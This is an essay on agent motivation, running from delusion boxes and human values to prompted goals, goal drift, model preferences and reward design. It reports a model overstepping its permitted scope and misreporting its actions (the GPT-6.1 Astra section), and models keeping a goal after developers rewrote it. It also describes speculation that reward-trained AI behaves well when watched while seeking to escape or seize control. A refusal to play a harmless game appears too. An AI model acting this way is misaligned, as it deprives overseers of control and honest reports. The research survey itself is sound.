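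Dewey's observation-utility agents are of the first kind. But keeping the function fixed doesn't solve everything, because it also matters what the function is about. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its sensor readings before it receives them. If U_now counts the paperclips in the machine's camera images, the machine can set the box to show 1,000 of them. This leaves its evaluator untouched and is the best plan by its present function. Ring and Orseau argued that an idealised reinforcement learner would use the box, and so would an agent whose goal was a certain observation. An agent that sought knowledge would have little use for it, because it would learn nothing from images it had chosen itself.

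Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the agent should infer a model of its environment from its observations and then apply its utility function to that model. Such a machine predicts that if it switched the box on, it would see 1,000 paperclips but none would exist, so it scores the plan at 0. This is close to Beren Millidge's idea of applying the function to the agent's estimate of the world, and it has the same weakness when that estimate is reorganised.

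For a person, "maximise my utility" may not mean anything so definite. If her utility function only describes her preferences, telling her to maximise it gives her no new aim, because she already prefers what it tells her to do. Suppose the woman saving for a house can make an investment that has an 80% chance of getting her the house, which has a utility of 1. Otherwise she will be left renting without savings, which has a utility of 0. The expected utility of investing is 0.8. She could instead take a pill that would make her love her cold flat above everything, so that her new utility function would assign 1 to living there with her savings intact. Her present function assigns that life 0.6, so she refuses the pill and invests.

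Wanting a high number for its own sake would not give her a good reason to take the pill. She would have to think that 1 on the new function is more than 0.8 on the old one, but numbers from different utility functions can't be compared in this way because each function's zero point and scale are arbitrary. The machine can aim at a high reading because it contains a register with a number in it, and she has no such register. She could aim at feeling satisfied, which is a real state, but then she would want a feeling and not utility in the decision theorist's sense. Or she could want her preferences to be fulfilled, whatever they happen to be, and the pill would be an easy way to arrange that.

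### Caring about whatever is right

Michael Smith used a similar distinction in *The Moral Problem* to argue about moral motivation. He imagines planning to vote for a libertarian party because he thinks it is right, until someone convinces him that his basic values are mistaken and he should vote for the social democrats. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will now want to vote for them. Some philosophers hold that moral beliefs have no motivating force of their own. Smith thinks they can explain this change only by saying that good people have a standing desire to do whatever is right, under that description, and derive their other moral desires from it.

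Smith objects that good people care directly about their children, honesty, justice and the welfare of others. He calls it a fetish to care about these things only because they are right. He compares this to Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. The man has one thought too many if he has to think that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

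Critics such as Hallvard Lillehammer have replied that the desire to do what is right isn't always a fault. It can keep someone decent when his affection has faded, and it makes sense for a person who is unsure what morality requires. That seems correct, but it only supports having this desire alongside direct concerns. Smith's objection applies more easily to a desire for "my utility". A father whose only basic desire was for high utility would care about his daughter because she happened to rank highly in his preferences, and he would have no objection to a pill that replaced her in those preferences with something easier to look after.

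A wish to do whatever is right would at least not favour the pill merely because it would change his opinions. The pill would change his preferences, but convincing him that neglecting his daughter is right wouldn't make it right. A person who wishes to do right is also unusually open to declared objectives. If the man in the shop had this wish, anyone who convinced him that an even number of belt loops was right would give him a motive to count them, just as the machine built to do whatever people ask would start making staples if a visitor asked it to.

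### Reward as evidence

People also talk as if they could be wrong about what they value. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, suggest that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about its own values and reasons about them much as it does about anything else. On this view, reward helps people find out what they want but isn't itself the thing they want. In their example, a man who thinks he values power finds himself squeamish about stepping on other people to get it. If he realises he would always have felt this way, he has learned something about his values. But when someone's feelings change permanently after having a child, it makes more sense to say that their values have changed.

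The theory explains why a sensible person might disregard a drug rush. Suppose a man who joins a choir thinks there is a 20% chance that he really values singing. If he does, he has a 90% chance of feeling wonderful at the first rehearsal, and if he doesn't, the chance is 10%. When he does feel wonderful, the probability that he values singing rises to

0.2·0.9 ÷ (0.2·0.9 + 0.8·0.1) ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose he had taken a drug that gives him a 95% chance of feeling wonderful whether or not he values singing. The feeling is equally likely either way, so it is no evidence that he values singing, and the probability that he does stays at 20%.

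Wentworth and Lorell compare the values that reward is evidence of to a strange object in a computer-generated video. The object doesn't exist outside the video, but viewers can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that a consistent set of values compactly explains her reward signals. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim and that human rewards might not fit it.

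de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, defends a similar view as a solution to a puzzle. Reward is supposed to be a simple innate signal that drives learning, and it is also supposed to be what an agent ultimately tries to get. If people were really after the simple signal, then science and love would be mere means to it, and the best life would consist of pressing a button. If reward is instead the achievement of sophisticated goals, as Juechems and Summerfield propose, someone has to explain how people learn those goals without already having a goal to guide the learning. De Font-Reaulx separates the two roles. The signal is evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, and the mind aims at basic value, just as a pattern of light on the retina is evidence about distance without being what a person sees.

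On this view, wireheading would be like staring at an optical illusion to make a room look bigger. A person can also revise her values without a new reward. For example, she may want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories. De Font-Reaulx adds that the ordinary temporal-difference rule can still arrive at the right values if the reward signal is correct on average. If basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the rule will learn the wrong values.

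That last condition is a problem for both versions, because calling a signal misleading requires some idea of what it should have indicated. One reader objected to Wentworth and Lorell that some people say they like a drug, not that it has hacked their reward system. The reader suggested that people call a reward unreliable when they dislike the idea of themselves pursuing it, so the judgment expresses one of their desires rather than a fact they have discovered about themselves. Someone whose allergy pill makes him tired may first blame the pill for his lack of progress that evening, then decide that he simply wants to go to bed. Compactness doesn't obviously settle such cases either, since after ten years of addiction, the most compact account of a man's rewards might be that he values heroin.

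Another reader gave the example of rats that find salt unpleasant until they lack it. Their rewards seem to show that they disvalue salt at first and value it later, but it is more illuminating to say they valued a stable bodily balance throughout. A reply under the essay accepted this reading if it explains the rewards more compactly. A person may also have no single reward signal to interpret. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* notes that people are widely thought to use several systems for learning values. If these systems have different reward functions, a person has no unique reward function, and her signals could be evidence for conflicting values.

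De Font-Reaulx also holds that every motive aims to track expected basic value. This sounds like the fetish Smith complained of, since a mother would seem to care about her daughter only as something that has high expected basic value. De Font-Reaulx could answer that the mother needn't think about basic value, just as someone looking at a tree needn't think about the light on her retina. But then "basic value" describes how the mother's mind works, and what she wants is for her daughter to do well.

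## Objectives given in words to language models

The speaker who failed to interest the man in belt loops would have more success with a language model. If he told a shopping assistant built on one to order only trousers with an even number of belt loops, it would probably start checking product descriptions without asking what is good about even numbers. It would look for odd numbers just as readily. This seems to be a counterexample to grounding, because a declared objective appears to be enough to move the agent. Whether it is one depends on why the assistant acts on its prompt (the text a user or developer gives it).

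### How a prompt steers a model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −ln p(actual next word | the text so far),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Maria wanted to reach the coast before dark, so she took the motorway." If the model gives "took" a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9, and if it gives the word 0.2, the loss is 1.6. A model that has picked up how people in a hurry behave will guess better here. The text is full of people who state a goal and then act on it, so the model learns what someone with a given goal would probably do next.

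At this stage the model only continues documents. If someone types "Find me trousers with six belt loops", it may add two more requests, because the line looks like part of a list of customers' requests. Developers therefore train it to imitate examples of helpful responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which people or automated graders score its responses. The prompts include requests for a summary of a letter, a repair to a program and a poem without the letter e. The rewarded outcome differs from prompt to prompt, but carrying out the request usually earns reward, within limits that the developers set. So the model acquires a general disposition to carry out requests.

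A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, normally stay fixed while people use it, so a typed objective is an input to a disposition the model already has. The model's makers have, in effect, connected its behavior to words. Telling a thermostat a new temperature does nothing because its makers connected the heating to a dial. The model resembles the paperclip machine whose designers made it do whatever visitors ask, except that nobody wrote the model's obedience as a line of code.

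### Value functions that take a goal as an input

Reinforcement learning researchers had already studied agents that can take up a new goal at once. An ordinary critic estimates V(state), the value of a situation given one fixed source of reward. In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind instead used a single function, V(state, goal), to cover many goals. The temporal-difference rule works as before, except that the reward depends on the current goal g:

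error = r_g + γ·V(next, g) − V(now, g)

Imagine a hospital robot in a corridor with doors numbered 1 to 20. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving at whichever door a nurse names. With γ = 0.9, a place one step from the goal is worth 1, a place two steps away is worth 0.9, and in general

V(state, goal) = 0.9^(d − 1),

where d is the number of steps left. Suppose its engineers train it on every door except 13, and the network learns that value depends on the distance between the robot's position and the door. A nurse now sends it from door 10 to door 13. A step to door 11 would leave it two steps away, in a place worth 0.9, while a step to door 9 would leave it four steps away, in a place worth 0.73. So it heads for door 13, although arriving there has never brought it any reward.

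The same robot may fail badly if the nurse names door 40, which is on the next floor. Larger numbers have always been further along the corridor, so it may go to door 20 and stay there. If she tells it to make the patients comfortable, she hasn't given it a goal in a form it can use.

Some methods of training language models use a critic that reads the prompt and the response so far, so the critic is a function of this kind. The robot is also a useful comparison for models trained in other ways, because it shows why a new goal can work immediately and where it might stop working. The belt-loop rule is new, but it resembles thousands of requests in a model's training, such as finding a blue shirt or a hotel with parking. A goal that takes weeks of work, or that conflicts with everything else in the model's context, may be more like door 40. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of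 Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent coped well when researchers changed its task without making it harder, but that harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

This explanation mostly rules out strict grounding for language models. An assistant can follow the belt-loop rule without having been rewarded for doing so, and even its disposition to follow instructions can come partly from imitating examples. Steven Byrnes can accept this, because his claim is about brains and he thinks language models get their abilities mainly by imitation. A weaker point still applies to both brains and language models. The words move the assistant only because earlier training made it responsive to words of that sort. A model that has only been pretrained could respond to the same rule by writing another customer's question.

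### How much of its ability a model uses

An assistant can take up a task and still do it carelessly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use their abilities for a goal in the prompt. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

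Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A weak model can score 1 if it does the best it can, so the measure separates effort from skill.

The researchers estimated what a model could do by testing it on each part of the task separately, then simulating its performance on the full task if it did each part as well as it had separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of sixteen readings by about 0.2 cm. All the models took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task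 than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once and built a poor tower.

Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully goal-directed, and the length of the text they had to process didn't explain the shortfall. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, though not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

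Low effort may also mean that another objective is influencing the model. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. They compare this to people weighing an explicit goal against saving energy. If that is right, the goal in the prompt is one of several influences, and the others come from training.

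### Points against stated pain

A prompt can give a model a goal and also a reason not to pursue it. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had nine models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers told each model that its goal was to maximise points, and each chose 3 in all 50 runs. In another version, the researchers added that choosing 3 would bring momentary pain, and varied its intensity from 1 to 10.

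Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ switched from mostly choosing 3 to mostly choosing other options once the stated pain passed a certain level. For GPT-4o, each extra point on the pain scale multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by about 0.2. Odds of 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%) would fall to 0.8 to 1 (44%) at the next level and 0.16 to 1 (14%) at the one after.

Other models did not trade points off against stated pain or pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the stated pain at every intensity, but when choosing 2 brought stated pleasure, it almost always took the points. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness made it avoid anything painful, while training for helpfulness made it keep to the user's goal when nothing harmful was involved. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, sometimes citing a concern about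 endorsing addictive behaviour.

The results were inconsistent. When the researchers described the pain in words, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain, perhaps because it didn't rank the two descriptions as people would. The models tested are also no longer current. Still, the study shows that describing a consequence can pull a model away from its stated goal, even though no model received any pain or anything it could spend its points on.

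### Drift from an assigned goal

People who use models as agents, giving them tools and leaving them to work, also need the goal to last. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation, they gave an agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the fund's companies. The agent then traded for a series of simulated quarters while it received emails and news that favoured the opposite goal, such as profit. None of the messages directly instructed it to change its goal. The drift score compares its trades with those it made when nobody pressed it:

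drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share invested in line with it under pressure.

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

When the system prompt only stated that the goal was profit, drift scores for four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to cut emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Both ranges fell sharply when the researchers added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal. An agent can therefore follow the same objective closely or loosely depending on its wording. Messages arguing that abandoning the goal would help pension funds also worked better than blunt demands. The researchers take this as a sign that training for helpfulness still influenced the agents when they had an explicit goal.

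In a harder test, the agents first had to pursue profit as a means and then return to cutting emissions. The longer they spent on profit, the more they drifted from that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but it sometimes failed to sell those it already had.

The agents may have drifted from their goal because they copied the pattern of the earlier replies attributed to them, as a model trained to continue documents might do. When Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The amount of text after the goal seems to matter less, since most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length. Most of the correlations behind the copying explanation were not statistically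 significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, the models held to the profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift. But when these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from that goal, many of them continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal. Some of the others seemed to identify the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

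The researchers also rewrote the system prompt partway through, replacing the profit goal with an emissions goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Commitment to an adopted goal could produce this behaviour, but so could copying the pattern of earlier trades. With extended reasoning, Claude usually switched, as one would expect if it was more likely to check its instructions than to continue the pattern.

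### Preferences that nobody typed in

Models also make choices when no prompt gives them a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies at random around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

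P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1 and both variances are 0.5, this is Φ(1), or 84%.

These utilities fitted the choices of larger language models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes in larger models. Some of the preferences were disturbing. Without being asked to make such a trade, GPT-4o made choices implying that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

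Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems of their own. But a utility function can fit an agent's choices without showing what moves the agent. As evidence that the utilities do more than describe choices, they report that they could predict them from activity inside the models. They also asked free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Both results suggest that the preferences don't come only from the A-or-B question format, but naming a painting doesn't show that a model would act to save it.

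Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences would make a model work harder. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was one the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

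| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, against none | 77% |
| "World-class" at the task, against "skilled" | 61% |
| A harmful cause for the winner, against no cause | 41% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the appeal to make an effort improved the work in 25. So the models could do better work, and the judges could recognise it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that the preferred outcomes have any value as incentives.

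The preferences could be real despite this result. A surgeon who would rather save her friend than a stranger may still operate on both with equal care. Developers train models to do good work for everyone, and this training could outweigh a preference between two sponsors. The results for harmful causes show that a consequence in the prompt can affect the work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this effect may come from a trained aversion to harm rather than from the fitted utilities.

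Critics have also questioned whether the choices reveal a single set of preferences. Suppose a model's answers follow the order A, B, C in 60% of samples and the order C, A, B in the other 40%. It then prefers A to B every time, and both A and B to C 60% of the time. These majorities fit the single ranking A, B, C, which hides the fact that C comes first in 40% of samples. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model's repeated choices combine several orderings in this way. A related problem arises when developers use models to estimate what a person wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments about people's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

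The preferences a model expresses also depend on how it is asked. *Stated* preferences are what an agent says it prefers, and *revealed* preferences are what its choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction from economics to the principles that models endorse and the decisions they make in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the match between the two depends heavily on whether models may decline to choose. When models could be neutral about abstract values, their weak preferences dropped out and the rest matched their forced choices in the scenarios much better. When they could also be neutral in the scenarios, many answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference" so often that the match fell to about zero or below. Forcing a model to choose can therefore produce a ranking where it would otherwise have expressed no preference.

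A decision about an imaginary scenario also has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for relying on such decisions, and they made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. A model might choose between sorting a list of words and sorting one twice as long, or between inventing four metaphors and inventing eight. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for other tasks with outputs of the same length, and the difference was greater in more capable models. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These questions were rated 310 points lower on the Elo scale used for chess players, which means that models would choose an otherwise similar question about 86% of the time.

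The models' aversion to tedium is one of the best candidates for a preference that arose without anyone giving it to them as a goal. Wang and colleagues note that training often rewards models for tedious work. Other findings are harder to interpret. Models strongly preferred questions that the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of thing models write when free to write anything. The researchers call this seeking leisure, but it may only show that models tend towards text that is easy for them to produce.

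The two experiments from 2026 are consistent if undeclared preferences matter mainly where the prompt leaves something open. Wang's models could choose either task and still follow their instructions. Zhou and Ackerman's models had a fixed task, and following the prompt meant doing it well, whichever outcome the sponsor funded. By the same reasoning, the shopping assistant might regularly pick whichever trousers with an even number of belt loops had the shortest product description to read.

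### Principles in the prompt and principles in training

A developer who wants the assistant never to mislead customers can put that rule in every prompt or train the model on it. One way of training, called context distillation, starts with a model that has the rule in its prompt and teaches a copy to respond in the same way without it. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in 2021. If C is the text of the rule, x is a customer's question and y is a possible answer, training reduces

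D = Σ p(y | C, x) · ln[p(y | C, x) ÷ q(y | x)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers, p is the model with the rule in front of it and q is the copy without it. Suppose a customer asks whether a pair of trousers will shrink. With the rule in the prompt, the model answers honestly 90% of the time, and the copy does so 40% of the time. Then D = 0.9·ln(0.9 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1·ln(0.1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.55. Training brings D towards 0 by raising the copy's 40% towards 90%.

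Anthropic's constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a list of written principles to generate training data. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and then learns to give the rewritten answer directly. Later, a model judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and those judgments supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

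In both methods, the words shape the model's weights and needn't appear in the conversation afterwards. A user therefore can't delete the rule, and it doesn't compete for influence with a long record of bad trades. But the developer gives up some control. The developer can read a prompt's exact wording and change a line in a minute, whereas a trained model follows whatever pattern it picked up from the examples. If all the examples involved clothes, the model might apply the rule carefully to shrinkage but not to the shop's credit terms.

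Evidence from 2026 suggests that text in a prompt often influences a model less than training on text does. *Mind the Gap* reports that putting models' own stated ranking of 16 values in the prompt did not reliably make them act on it. Højmark and colleagues trained a late snapshot of o3 on invented documents about a grader, and these largely determined whether the model kept its promise. But the documents described somebody else's preferences and didn't give the model principles to follow. Earlier, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in scenarios that were not in its training.

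These studies used different texts and different tests, so they don't isolate the effect of putting a rule in the prompt rather than training the model on it. An experimenter could put a constitution in one model's prompt, train a copy of the model on the same constitution, and then show both the emails from Arike's investment fund. The trained copy might well follow the constitution for longer. It might also be harder to redirect when the developer had a good reason to change the goal, like the models that kept buying profitable stocks after Menon's team rewrote their instructions.

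### The limits on GPT-6.1 Astra

A prompt often contains a limit as well as a goal, as when a programmer asks an agent to repair a program without touching anything outside one folder. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within such limits. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, or used external tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

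The same model had shown less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Everitt's team found a similar fault in models that measured each block once. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A folder that the agent may not open is also an obstacle, and an agent disposed to get around obstacles won't necessarily treat a prohibition differently from a broken link.

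Training could produce such a model even if every prompt stated the limit clearly. Suppose an agent that stays within its limits completes 70% of its tasks, and one that ignores them completes 90%. If the grader catches 10% of violations and gives those no reward, the agent that ignores the limits earns an average reward of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.7 for the agent that respects them. Training would favour violations unless the grader caught more than about 22% of them. This is only a possible explanation, since OpenAI has not yet investigated the cause of the regression.

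The press accounts give no failure rates, so the case shows only that the limits were not reliable enough for OpenAI to release the model. The case also weakens one way of checking for drift, which is to ask the agent what its goal is. This worked in the investment fund, where agents that had drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal when Arike's team asked them at the end. But the answers can't serve as a check if the agent misreports its own actions.

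### Whether this is motivation

Arike's team adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals because this helps to predict what it will do. They avoided claims about what goes on inside their agents. By Dennett's standard, language models have motives. The assistant with the belt-loop rule passes over a pair with seven loops, tries another shop when the first has nothing suitable, and stops when it finds a pair with six. It also has something like a desire in Michael Smith's sense, because when it finds seven loops, it keeps looking instead of revising the rule.

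Keeling and colleagues describe a more deflationary view, in which a model may represent how strongly pain moves people and use this to imitate them, without being moved by pain itself. A novelist does something similar when she works out what a jealous husband would do next. The null result with the sponsors fits this view, because the models ranked outcomes consistently but did no better work for the ones they ranked high. Keeling and colleagues think research into what happens inside models could eventually help decide between this view and the alternative, that some of these representations do motivate the model.

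But the comparison with the novelist has a limit, because she only works out what the husband would do, whereas the assistant places the order. Once a model has tools, its predictions about what a helpful agent would do become actions, so Astra's failure to ask permission was a problem for OpenAI whether or not the model was only playing a part.

On Timothy Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward in learning. A model whose weights no longer change doesn't learn in this sense from a successful order, so it would have no intrinsic desire for even-looped trousers, however persistently it searched for them. The alien that was born knowing everything didn't learn either, so someone who grants that the alien had desires can't deny them to the assistant merely because it has stopped learning.

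"Motivation" seems a better word for the trained disposition to carry out requests than for the goal in any one prompt. The disposition is present in every conversation, and it competes with other trained tendencies, such as avoiding harm and keeping answers short. The belt-loop rule has an effect only while it is in the text the model reads. If the user starts a new conversation the next day without mentioning the rule, and the assistant has kept no notes, the assistant will order trousers with seven loops if they fit better. The man in the shop would still count the loops the next day if his friends' approval had taught him to like even numbers.

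## Ways of specifying goals for advanced AI

Suppose a designer wants an advanced AI to help people get what they want, and wants this goal to last beyond a single conversation. She can do more than put the goal in a prompt. She could define it as a formula over the AI's world model. She could write a reward function and let the AI's desires form through learning. She could find the concept of helping people inside a trained AI and manually raise the value the AI has learned to give it. Or she could state the goal to an AI that has already learned to follow such statements.

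| Method | What the designer supplies | What gives the goal its force | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective over the world model | A formula that scores predicted futures | The step that ranks plans | The formula omits part of what people want, or its terms stop fitting the world model |
| Reward function | A signal, and situations to learn in | Learned value built up from reward | The machine exploits flaws in the signal or keeps a mistaken early lesson |
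| Edited learned value | A concept and a number | Learned value set by hand | The edit reaches the wrong concept, or the concept changes |
| Objective in words | A sentence | A trained disposition to act on sentences | The disposition is narrow, or other trained tendencies outweigh it |

She also has to decide what counts as "what they want". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI could be aligned to. It includes people's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if better informed, their well-being and their values. Suppose a man who has decided to quit smoking tells his assistant to order cigarettes. Ordering them would follow his instruction and fit his past purchases, but it would be bad for his well-being and probably go against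 his informed preferences.

### Scoring predicted futures

Steven Byrnes sketches one way to score an AI's plans in *Reward Function Design*, a collection of his ideas from December 2025. The AI scores each plan on how well it fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores. The designer of a helpful AI could replace the paperclip concept with one about people getting what they want.

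Suppose the smoker wants to quit, and one plan is to lock him in his flat for a month. This plan scores 0.9 for getting him what he wants and 0.1 for leaving him in control, an average of 0.5. Ordering nicotine patches scores 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.75, so the machine orders patches. The concept of control has to apply to the whole plan. If it required only that he end up in control, the machine could lock him in and let him out later.

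Like the paperclip machine's goal, this one affects behavior through the step that ranks plans. But the designer has to connect both concepts to something in the machine's world model, and Beren Millidge's argument that such functions must be learned applies to both. In his 2026 essay *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that he doesn't know how to install a complicated goal described in ordinary language. He has ideas only for goals that are simple, concrete, easy to check immediately or about people's feelings.

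Pleasing people is a goal of that sort, but a poor substitute for helping them. Byrnes expects that a machine ruthlessly pursuing people's immediate satisfaction with its answers would say whatever convinced them. If it pursued their long-term satisfaction, it might seize control and brainwash them.

A reader of Byrnes's work doubted that a simple constraint would hold back a capable planner. Someone who dislikes a smelly passage on her way to work can put on a mask, and her dislike of the smell gives her no reason not to. Similarly, a machine might find a plan that takes control from people without matching its concept of people losing control. The objection is weaker if the machine also cares about keeping that concept accurate, but then the designer has to specify another goal.

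### Rewarding the machine for helping

Byrnes has more hope for reward functions. His work concerns "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical future AI that can do the impressive things people do and learns roughly the way he thinks brains do. Its programmers could give it any reward function they liked, and he considers this choice by far their most important influence on what it will want. He has called for researchers to make reward function design a field of its own. As evidence that good reward functions are possible, he notes that human drives produce at least some people who are kind even when it doesn't benefit them.

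According to *Reward Function Design*, almost every published reward function depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes calls these functions "behaviourist". Suppose the smoker's assistant gets a reward of 1 when he says he is satisfied and −1 when he catches it misleading him. A lie he never discovers brings no penalty, so the assistant can learn to avoid getting caught instead of to be honest. Byrnes expects this to generalise badly in a powerful machine, which might behave well when watched while looking for a chance to escape control.

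One reader replied that a reward function is only a starting point, and that people may have to teach AIs over time, as they do children. Byrnes agrees that the training environment matters but thinks that no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function. He points out that identical twins have remarkably similar personalities even when they grow up in different families in the same country. This is evidence that innate differences matter a great deal among people, but it is weak evidence of how much a very different kind of learner would depend on its upbringing. He argues more persuasively that a machine that keeps learning after its release will eventually learn from the real world, which its programmers can't design.

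### Mistaking value or advantage for reward

A designer can avoid writing the reward function by hand if she has a program learn it from people's choices. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the program looks for rewards that explain which clips they prefer. The usual model is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the total reward within a clip. If clip A contains 1 more unit of reward than clip B, people should choose it about 73% of the time.

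But people also care about where a clip is leading. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, studied what happens if people judge each step by how far it falls short of the best one available. The standard measure of this is the advantage:

advantage of a step = value of taking it and then acting as well as possible − value of the present situation.

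Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and is three steps from a door, where its task ends, so its position is worth −3. A step towards the door loses 1 point and leaves the robot in a position worth −2, so the advantage of that step is (−1 − 2) − (−3) = 0. A step away leaves it in a position worth −4, so the advantage is (−1 − 4) − (−3) = −2. If a program uses these advantages as rewards by mistake, the robot still goes to the door, because the best step always scores 0 and any other step scores less.

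But the program may not learn exactly these numbers. When people compare clips of equal length, adding 1.5 to the score of every step leaves all the comparisons unchanged. Steps towards the door then score 1.5 and steps away score −0.5. The robot gains 1 every time it steps away and back, and it can do this forever, whereas reaching the door ends the reward. If the learned scores are too low instead, a robot with an endless task may stop too soon.

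Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations on small grids and compared robots that treated the learned advantage as a reward with robots that simply took the step with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better by checking whether the robot could gain by looping and whether the best behaviour ended the task. The problem shrank when they included clips that continued, with a reward of 0, after the task ended. They also argue that mistaking the advantage for a reward does no harm in the usual way of training language models, which treats each response as a separate choice.

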